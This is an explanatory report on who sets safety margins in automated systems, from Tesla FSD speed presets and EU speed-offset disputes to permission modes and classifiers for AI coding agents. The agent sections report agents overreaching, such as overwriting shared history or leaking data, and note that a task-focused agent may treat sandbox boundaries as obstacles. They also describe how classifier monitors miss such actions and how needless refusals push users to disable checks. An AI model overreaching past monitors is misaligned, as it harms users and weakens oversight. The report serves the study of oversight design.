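Some of the best-known evidence concerns anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. *Improved Safety through Technical Measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) compared taxis in Munich with and without these brakes and found about as many accidents in both groups. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo, 1997) found that Norwegian taxis with anti-lock brakes followed other vehicles more closely. The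 Norwegian study was observational, so the drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes may have differed in other ways.

Drivers may become less attentive when they use adaptive cruise control. In *Behavioural adaptation to adaptive cruise control (ACC)* (Rudin-Brown and Parker, 2004), 18 people followed another car on a test track. With the system on, they did better at a side task but reacted more slowly to a hazard signal.

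These studies make it likely that some drivers adapt, but they don't reliably measure how much of a system's benefit is lost. The taxi studies covered professional drivers and a technology that acts only during hard braking. The test track had few of the distractions of a daily commute, and a short trial cannot show whether drivers become less attentive over months. A designer therefore has reason to measure what drivers do with a new setting, but not to assume that drivers will cancel out its whole benefit.

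### From "Sloth" to "Mad Max"

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, gives drivers a much broader choice. The software steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Drivers in the United States can choose from five presets: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Just Auto reports that these range from driving under the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. The preset also affects how often the car overtakes and changes lanes, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

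Tesla introduced the current Mad Max mode in October 2025, reviving a name it first used in 2018. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes the company's claim that the mode offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry mode. Magid's newspaper column, *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, mentions reports of speeds up to 85 mph. Magid avoided Mad Max in his own Tesla but tried the other four modes, and worried about the safety of two of them and about getting a ticket.

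In February 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because an earlier FSD profile, called Assertive, could roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign. The car could pass the sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no one moving nearby, visibility was good and all the roads had low speed limits. Tesla removed the behaviour with a software update and said it knew of no crashes caused by it.

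These conditions were an attempt to limit the risk of rolling past a stop sign, which a person driving by hand might also do at an empty junction. But the law requires a full stop, and a driver who selected Assertive had not judged each junction herself. The recall shows that a regulator can reject a behaviour even when the driver has chosen it. When Mad Max appeared in 2025, Engadget noted new reports of Teslas rolling past stop signs, although these reports do not show how often it happened.

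### Two US inquiries

The US regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver-assistance mode in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that the mode could exceed speed limits. The agency said the driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, as Shepardson reports in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*. Tesla did not immediately comment, but it had reposted a message recommending the mode to people running late. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome.

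The request is separate from a wider investigation into traffic violations with any FSD profile. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) records that the agency opened this investigation on 7 October 2025 to cover an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. At the start, NHTSA had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles.

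In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a formal list of questions about how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. By then the agency knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable. If none of these overlap, the total had risen from 58 to 80. Tesla's answers were due by 19 January 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them to 23 February. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Regulators say many drivers in the accidents reported that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

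The investigation appears to have still been open in October 2026, when UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned it without reporting that it had been closed or upgraded. NHTSA upgraded a different FSD investigation in March 2026, which concerns how the system handles glare, dust and other causes of poor visibility, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

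### The speed setting that Tesla removed

American drivers once had a separate setting for how far above the speed limit FSD would go, such as 10 km/h. A Tesla owner writes on Electrek that Tesla replaced this setting with the profiles when it released version 14 of FSD in October 2025.

SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* instead dates the removal to July 2026, but gives no source. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because 凤凰网 also connects the removal to the release of version 14 in 2025, and Magid complained about the lost setting while Mad Max was still new. The confusion may have arisen because the dispute returned to the news in summer 2026, when Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, defended removing the setting.

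According to 凤凰网, Elluswamy called the maximum-speed setting an "anti pattern", a programming term for a common solution that seems useful but causes problems. Tesla had no plans to restore the setting and was instead working to make FSD follow each driver's preferences more closely.

A reasonable argument for combining speed with driving style is that Tesla can avoid combinations that work badly. For example, a car that overtakes readily but isn't allowed to go much faster than the vehicle it is passing will spend a long time in the other lane. A speed cap that makes sense on an empty street may also be awkward in fast traffic.

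But a bundled preset rules out combinations that work well. A driver might want brisk lane changes without exceeding the limit, or a calm style at the speed of the surrounding traffic. With five presets, she has to accept whatever speed comes with the style. The Electrek columnist finds Sloth and Chill too slow and usually keeps the car in Standard, which is only the closest match to the speed he wants.

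Owners also complain that the presets change from one software update to the next. Some say Standard has become too fast, while others say Mad Max sometimes drives below the speed limit. Some report that they often have to take over because the speed is wrong. These accounts are anecdotal, and nobody seems to have tested successive versions on the same roads. Differences in roads and traffic could explain some of the complaints. If the presets do change, drivers have to relearn them even if they never touch the setting.

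Software that learns each driver's preferences would turn the speed setting into an adaptive margin. Drivers might take over less often, but they would find the speed harder to predict than one they had entered themselves.

The driver still has to pay for any speeding ticket. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver said he had not been driving because Autopilot was on, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*. The police replied that driver assistance does not replace the driver. The old setting at least let drivers limit the speed they would have to answer for. Now they can only pick a slower preset or intervene.

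### Europe's dispute over speeding

European drivers do not get the five profiles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half, and says the European software "differs substantially" from the American version (Electrek, 2026). Two functions control how the car treats speed limits. Speed Offset lets the driver choose a percentage above the detected limit, and Contextual Max Speed adjusts the maximum speed to the surroundings (Claims Journal, 2026).

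Speed Offset originally went up to 50%, so a driver could let the car travel at up to 75 km/h where the limit was 50, or 45 km/h where it was 30. On 29 September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, asked the European Commission and EU member states to reject both functions, though not FSD as a whole. ETSC set out its position in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

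Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* explains ETSC's legal case. Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 of UN Regulation 171 prohibits driver assistance systems from letting the driver set a default offset that raises the maximum speed above the limit. The Dutch approval relies on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, which allows exemptions for new technology, but ETSC argues that this exemption did not cover Speed Offset.

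ETSC's objection to Contextual Max Speed is narrower. According to Traficom, Finland's transport agency, this function adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate, and it deviates from current legislation. ETSC accepts that road layout and markings can help a car work out the limit, but it objects to using other vehicles' speed, since they may all be speeding. It does not claim as plainly that this function breaches Regulation 171.

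InsideEVs reports that Tesla defends Speed Offset by saying the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Tesla also released a study in September 2026 claiming that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. RDW also says the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. An Estonian official gave the same reason for approving the system, although speeding remained a concern there.

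This answer settles who pays a fine, but not whether a manufacturer may offer the setting. Carmakers have a better argument for some flexibility. In 2023, in expert discussions of UN rules for driver assistance, the carmakers' association OICA argued that drivers should decide on speed because a system can misread signs and because traffic flow also matters. At the same meeting, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented work on how differences in speed between vehicles correlate with crashes (*Assessment of speed variance*, 2023). A car that keeps to the limit adds to those differences when nearly everyone else is speeding, but so does a car that speeds among people who obey the limit, and a percentage chosen in advance is the same in both situations.

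The Belgian safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km in July 2026. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h road segments tested around Brussels and averaged 44 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). The screen often showed a limit of 50 even though the system had recognised the 30 sign. The test used neither of the disputed functions, but an offset can make this kind of error worse. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h street, even a 10% offset allows 55 km/h.

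### The offset shrinks to 10%

On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced an agreement with Tesla to cap the offset at 10% and promised to support rapid approval across the EU. On 3 November, RDW approved the change and a new name for the system in Europe, Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that Tesla itself had requested the changes.

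The offset also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). On a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the highest setting falls from 195 km/h to 143 km/h, though France has not approved the system. RDW says it checked how the changes work and found no undesirable effect on the car's behaviour. It describes the offset as a way to deviate from the speed limit when safety and traffic flow require it.

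A 10% offset still lets the driver set a speed above the limit, so the reduction alone does not resolve ETSC's legal objection. The reset might help Tesla's case, because the paragraph ETSC cites concerns a default offset, and drivers now have to choose an offset again for every trip. No court or EU body appears to have decided whether that is enough.

Ten European countries, including the Netherlands, had allowed the system by early November. Approval for the whole EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says the vote may take place on 15 December. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the member states authorise FSD, the Commission must propose matching changes to Regulation 171, which applies to other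 manufacturers as well as Tesla.

### Who bears the risk

The driver answers to the law for the car's speed, but pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the physical risk. Suppose someone steps into a street with a 30 km/h limit, 12.7 metres ahead of a car. The driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s²:

| Speed of the car | Time to drive 1 km | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
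|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 120 s | 12.7 m | 0 km/h |
| 33 km/h (10% offset) | 109 s | 14.4 m | 19 km/h |
| 45 km/h (50% offset) | 80 s | 22.3 m | 45 km/h |

At 45 km/h, the car covers almost the whole distance before the driver starts to brake. She saves 40 seconds per kilometre, but the pedestrian loses nearly all the protection the limit provided. With the 10% offset, she saves only 11 seconds per kilometre, and the car still hits the pedestrian. The difference is greatest in this example because a car at the limit only just stops in the distance available. A pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead is safe at all three speeds.

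A driver who raises her car's speed gets all the time saved but shares the added danger with others, such as pedestrians. She may therefore choose a smaller safety margin than she would if she were a pedestrian, even if she judges the risk correctly. An insulin pump user who picks a lower glucose target has more reason to choose carefully, because she bears most of the added danger herself.

### What crash data can show

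Crash rates by FSD profile do not appear to be public, so nobody outside Tesla can say whether Mad Max is more dangerous than Chill, or by how much. *Article 39*, Tesla's dashboard of FSD safety data, separates collision rates by road type, time period and whether FSD or a person was driving. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

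Self-selection would distort a simple comparison of profiles, as it did with the insulin targets. Drivers may choose Hurry on an empty motorway and Chill in heavy rain, and people who like to drive fast may choose Mad Max more often.

To isolate a driving profile's effect on crashes, researchers would need to know which profile was active before each crash and how far people had driven with each one in similar conditions. They would also need to count crashes that happened just after the driver took over, since an assertive profile might lead to more last-second takeovers. Outsiders cannot easily collect this data. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn even about fatal crashes, because the federal records are redacted.

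## How do users set the limits of software agents?

A software agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files or uses online services on a user's behalf. The agent's software can carry out each action, ask the user first or refuse. Users influence this choice mostly through presets. Tesla drivers also use presets, but an agent's presets determine which actions need permission.

### Permission modes

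Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has six permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of its 2026 documentation, lists what the agent can do in each one without asking:

| Mode | What runs without a question |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as moving and copying |
| Plan | Reading files, and exploratory commands that pass an automatic check |
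| Auto | Everything that passes an automatic check |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything (meant for isolated machines only) |

The modes differ mainly in what happens to an action that nobody has approved in advance, and they do not form a simple scale from cautious to bold. In manual mode the agent asks the user for approval, in "don't ask" mode it refuses, and in bypass mode it goes ahead. In auto mode a second language model, the classifier, decides whether to allow the action. Users can also write rules for particular commands, and a rule that forbids a command applies in every mode.

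A user can also set a limit in conversation. If the user tells the agent not to upload any code yet, for example, the classifier will block uploads. Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and recommends a written rule when the user needs a guarantee. To lift a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers only that action.

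OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has two separate settings for its limits. The sandbox mode determines where the agent can write files and whether it can use the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask the user for approval. According to OpenAI, the agent can ask before every command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. A user who wants no interruptions can therefore choose "never" and still use the sandbox to restrict file writes and network access.

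OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that takes the user's place in answering the main agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI says it keeps the two agents separate because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, so it may treat a boundary as one more obstacle.

Automatic review is becoming standard in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By November, the documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

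### One threshold between acting and asking

Most of these presets sort actions by type. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) instead uses a small language model trained to judge each action in its context and route it to one of three outcomes: execute, ask or refuse.

The training data came from an agent that carried out tasks without any safety check on nine working office services, including a password manager, a ticketing system and an email server. Each action became a record of the task, the earlier steps and the proposed action. Some records also included a note about the user, for example that they wanted to confirm anything irreversible or had given standing approval for a routine job.

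Two other language models independently labelled every record, using a list of 14 patterns. For example, updating a single ticket counts as "execute". A payment without an amount or a file name that matches two files counts as "ask". Leaking data or destroying audit records counts as "refuse". The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set themselves.

The dataset had 9,203 records, including material adapted from five public benchmarks. The router was trained on 7,767 records and tested on the other 1,436. The email server's 198 records were kept separate to test the router on an unfamiliar service.

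For each action, the router calculates the probabilities of executing, asking and refusing, *p<sub>E</sub>*, *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>R</sub>*. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

$$q=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}$$

and lets the agent act if *q* is at least *τ*, the decision threshold. Below *τ*, it asks the user. Suppose that the probabilities are 55% for executing, 35% for asking and 10% for refusing. Then *q* is about 0.61, so the agent acts at *τ* = 0.5 and asks at *τ* = 0.68. The operator can change *τ* without retraining because the router applies it only after it has calculated the probabilities.

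Chen and colleagues measured two errors. A needless question concerns an action whose label was "execute". A missing question is an action labelled "ask" that the agent carried out without asking. Raising *τ* produces more needless questions and fewer missing ones, which gives a trade-off curve like those for robots and insulin pumps. The sum of the two error rates was lowest at *τ* = 0.68:

| Router | Needless questions | Missing questions | Harmful actions refused |
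|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, *τ* = 0.68 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Safety Sentry on the email server | 16.5% | 7.7% | 93.5% |

Part of Safety Sentry's lead reflects familiarity with the test's labels, because it had learned from thousands of examples labelled in the same way, while the general-purpose models had only written instructions. The researchers had chosen a *τ* of 0.68 using the test set itself. When they repeated the procedure and chose *τ* on separate data, they got 0.65 and almost the same error rates.

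The router adapted well to the notes about users. In paired records where adding a note changed the correct answer, its accuracy was 88.4% without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. When the notes were contradictory or out of date, Safety Sentry's accuracy dropped to 81%.

### What the three thresholds mean

The best-balanced threshold was 0.78 for the password manager (which Chen and colleagues class as high-risk), 0.50 for a medium-risk database service and 0.38 for the low-risk ticketing system. At 0.38, the agent may act even when, by the router's estimate, asking is more likely to be correct.

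The order looks sensible, but the calculation does not include how serious the harm is. It minimises the sum of the two error rates for each service, so a leaked password counts no more than a badly worded ticket. The differences must come from the cases in each service and the router's probabilities for them. They may also be partly due to chance, because the test set averages only 86 records per service.

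An owner who cares much more about harm than about interruptions should choose a higher threshold. If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as a needless question, then under the best-threshold formula the agent should act only when *q* is above 20/21, or about 95%, provided the router's probabilities are accurate.

The rule also has a gap, because *q* leaves out the probability of refusal. Suppose the router gives 50% to executing, 5% to asking and 45% to refusing. Refusing is not the most likely option, and *q* is 0.91, so the agent acts without asking, even at the password manager's threshold. A designer could close the gap by comparing *τ* with *p<sub>E</sub>* instead, and the agent would then ask in this case. The paper does not report how often such cases occur.

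No real users took part in the sweep. A question counted as a success whenever the label was "ask", whatever the user would have answered. The sweep also cannot show whether people would choose a suitable *τ*. Chen and colleagues say that finding one may take trial and tuning. On the unfamiliar email server, the same threshold led to more than three times the rate of needless questions, so an operator may have to find a new value for each service.

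### How often people approve and interrupt

The most detailed usage figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and describe the company's own product, Claude Code. The paper's comparison of users by experience covers interactive sessions up to early 2026 by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

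Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, people with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns and more experienced people about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers less favourably, saying that users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

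Interruptions would probably rise even if users became no more attentive, because users who approve everything in advance can't stop the agent by rejecting an action and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day, so they may differ from ordinary users in other ways.

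Users seem to interrupt software agents mostly for reasons that have little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of how well people guard against harm.

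These data come from a time when manual approval was the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier on 24 March, so users who stopped approving actions before then could not use it instead.

### Approval fatigue

People stop reading permission requests closely when nearly all of them are harmless, a tendency known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August announcement gives 97%. Neither source gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference may not be a trend.

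A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of the proposed actions are harmless, a careful user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read at least some requests. Users may pay more attention to plans than to single commands because plans come up less often and involve a decision about the work. Plans may also be wrong more often.

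Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. One permission request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

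The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Programmers working on their own projects might be more careful, but they might also see far more than 50 requests a day.

Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they receive. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allowed some commands to run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

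A higher, more cautious threshold could make an agent less safe if the requests tire the user. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. At a low threshold, it asks the user about 30 actions, including 8 harmful ones. The user reads every request and rejects 6 of the harmful actions, so 4 go ahead. At a high threshold, it asks about 300 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, but the tired user has stopped reading and rejects only 2 of them, so 8 go ahead. On a curve like Safety Sentry's, the high threshold would look safer because the agent asks about every harmful action.

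### Can a classifier answer instead?

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. A quick filter first answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier looks again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on real actions by its employees and on synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders:

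| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the nuisance interventions but more than doubles the missed hazards. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

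As with other alarms for rare hazards, most blocks may be needless even at a nuisance rate of 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified. Each needless block causes fairly little disruption, however, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way without involving the user. The software goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and users cannot change these thresholds.

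In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. The testers rejected only 6 that it would have allowed, so adding their review as a second check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The comparison does not show how many harmless commands each would have stopped.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model judged how severe the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These figures are not rates for ordinary use because they cover only flagged sessions. Users also chose their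 own mode, which weakens both this comparison and the company's claim that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic says its auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

Better instructions can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested classifiers on 2,643 synthetic actions and 28 rules. When the rules included examples of what they did and did not cover, one model detected 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Detection improved for all 23 models compared, and false alarms fell for 21. Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field. Real actions may also be less clear-cut than synthetic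 ones.

### A command has no stopping distance

A robot's safety filter can measure the distance to a wall and calculate whether the robot can still stop. A software agent has no comparable distance to measure before it deletes a file, leaks a password or misdirects an email. A threshold of 0.78 means the router is fairly confident in its label, but does not keep the agent any particular distance from harm. Of two actions with the same *q*, one might put a scratch file at risk and the other a customer database.

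An agent's possible actions are unlimited, because it can write a new program at any time. Engineers can simulate a car from a million starting states, but they cannot list every command an agent might produce. The November documentation for Claude Code lists more than 40 kinds of action that its classifier blocks by default. Most users will not remember them all, so they will find it hard to predict when the classifier will intervene.

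Whether a command is safe can also depend on what it affects. Deleting a folder is harmless if it contains temporary copies but disastrous if it contains the only originals. Sometimes the files are the same and only the permission differs. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether safety checks detect this difference by keeping an operation identical and changing only who authorised it. It also warns that users frustrated by repeated false refusals may switch the check off or grant broader permissions.

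A classifier needs information about the environment a command will run in, as well as the command itself. After tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic gave its classifier more of this information, including whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic failures and attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The closest equivalent to a stopping distance may be the ability to undo an action. Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without review partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes. A sandbox limits what irreversible actions can affect. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled actions by agents running on its models were irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only for those would ask about once every 125 actions, and a person might still read requests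 that infrequent carefully. However, the estimate relies on Claude's judgement of single actions, and a series of reversible actions can still do damage if nobody notices in time to undo them.

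## Who should set the margin, and how far should it move?

Most safety margins are set by more than one party, so the practical question is which part of the choice should belong to the operator, the employer or fleet manager, the manufacturer (overseen by a regulator), and the system itself. A Claude Code user, for example, picks a permission mode, but Anthropic decided how many blocked actions it takes before the software goes back to asking for permission. Similarly, an F-16 pilot picks a preset whose buffers were chosen by engineers.

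Ideally, whoever sets a margin would know enough to choose well, suffer if the choice is bad and answer for the result. No candidate meets all three conditions in every system:

| Candidate | Has information about | Bears which harm | Answers for it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Today's job and place, and what a delay costs | Most of it with an insulin pump, part of it in a car, little with a remote robot | Fines, discipline |
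| Employer or fleet manager | Results from many machines and operators | Damage and lost output | Liability for the workplace |
| Manufacturer or regulator | Brakes, sensors, tests and reported accidents | Little directly | Recalls and lawsuits, or political and court review |
| The system | Its current sensor readings | None | Nothing, so a person or company must answer |

An operator has the worst information when she works remotely. Feng and colleagues point out that a remote operator judges the ground from delayed and incomplete feedback, while the robot uses its own sensors on site, so their assessments of the same slope may differ.

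Operators also differ in how early they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch identical recordings of a robot in four simulated tunnels and step in once per tunnel, when they thought the robot needed help. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. The researchers' explanation is that people who know robots give them more time to solve a problem alone. A single margin would therefore probably feel late to some supervisors and early to others.

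An employer can learn from rare accidents much faster than a single supervisor. If the robots and buildings are similar, an employer with 50 robots could test two settings in 24 days each, while the supervisor would need more than three years for each. But the employer also gains from every minute saved and may accept a smaller margin than the people who walk past the robots would.

These differences are a reason to divide the choice. The manufacturer of the robot at the doorway knows the sensor error, so it could rule out any clearance below 10 cm. The employer could require 50 cm wherever people walk. The supervisor could choose freely within those limits, and the robot could add clearance when its camera is dirty.

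### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Researchers call automation adaptable if the person changes it, and adaptive if it changes by itself in response to the surroundings, the task or the person's condition. The sliders and presets described so far are adaptable. The robot that relaxed its risk level when it got stuck had an adaptive margin.

To adjust adaptable automation well, people have to judge their own performance, but they tend to be overconfident, according to research cited in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022). The argument for adaptive automation, which researchers proposed in the 1990s, starts from this weakness. The paper also cites an experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) in which an aid for recognising targets switched on according to how well the person was noticing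 changes. With this aid, people had less workload and were more aware of the situation than with no aid or with one that was always on.

Zhou and Liao want to apply this to alarms for people who watch construction sites on video. The system would lower the alarm threshold, and so give more alarms, when the operator seemed likely to miss a hazard. On a real site nobody knows at once whether the operator has missed something, so the system would estimate performance from brain activity. The researchers recorded brain activity in 70 construction workers as they judged 120 photographs safe or hazardous, and tested whether the recordings could separate strong performers from weak ones. They did not test an adaptive alarm in use. Workers might also object to an employer measuring their brain activity.

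### Advice that fits the driver's appetite for risk

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, tailored route and speed advice to the individual operator of a remotely driven off-road vehicle. Fifteen operators, who averaged more than eight hours of practice, drove the vehicle 15 times across a hillside near Beijing. They could take a longer, gentler route or a steeper, more direct one. The researchers trained the software on nine operators' drives and kept the other six operators' drives for validation and testing.

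Each operator first answered five questions about their confidence in controlling the vehicle and their preference for efficiency over safety. Scores ranged from 5 to 25. The researchers classed operators who scored 18 or more as aggressive, those who scored 13 or less as conservative, and the rest as neutral.

For every 10 cm square of ground near the vehicle, the software produces five estimates of how undesirable it is to drive there and five of a suitable speed. The operator's category determines how it combines them:

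- The aggressive setting averages all five costs and takes the highest speed.
- The neutral setting averages the three highest costs and takes the middle speed.
- The conservative setting takes the highest cost and the lowest speed.

Suppose the five cost estimates for the edge of a ditch are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The aggressive setting averages all five and gives the edge a cost of 0.36. The neutral setting averages the worst three, which gives 0.5, and the conservative setting uses only the worst, 0.8. A conservative route is therefore more likely to go around the edge. Averaging only the worst estimates is the idea behind conditional value at risk.

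The table shows the average recommendations on the test drives. The last column converts the speeds into travel time:

| Setting | Smallest clearance | Recommended speed | Time for 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.18 m | 1.07 m/s | 93 s |
| Neutral | 0.35 m | 0.68 m/s | 147 s |
| Conservative | 0.62 m | 0.43 m/s | 233 s |

Each additional centimetre of clearance adds about 3 seconds per 100 metres at both steps. The study measured clearance but not collisions or damage, so it is unclear whether the extra clearance is worth the added time.

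Meng and colleagues mainly tested whether the advice resembled what operators do. When the setting matched the driver, the recommended routes were on average 0.17 m from those of the aggressive test driver and 0.15 m from those of the conservative one. Routes from two existing methods that ignore preferences were 0.36 to 0.39 m away. With the opposite setting, the distance rose to about 0.6 m. So putting a driver in the wrong category can give him a worse fit than ignoring his preferences, though the study had only one test driver in each category.

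The questionnaire could easily misclassify a driver, and scoring 18 instead of 17 cuts the clearance by about half. Confidence also raises the score, so an overconfident driver gets faster advice and less room for error. Close imitation does not prove safety, since software that perfectly copied a reckless driver would do very well on this test.

Operators rated their expected workload at 34.7 out of 100 without the recommendations and 22.2 with them. They all rated the case without recommendations first, so the order may explain some of the drop. The preference stays fixed during a drive. Meng and colleagues plan to estimate it from the operator's recent control behaviour, which would make the margin fully adaptive.

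### A robot that learns when to ask for help

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, adapted a decision threshold instead of a distance. They trained software on 134 simulated missions to choose at each moment between continuing alone and asking the supervisor. The software gained a point when the robot explored new ground and lost one when the robot did not. It gained 6 to 11 points for a request that led to help and then to progress, and lost a point for an unanswered request if the robot made progress anyway.

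Twenty participants then supervised a real Spot robot outdoors in three 10-minute sessions, in random order. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it followed a fixed rule and asked when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third it used the learned policy. Throughout, participants also had to check the labels of objects the robot had detected.

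| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
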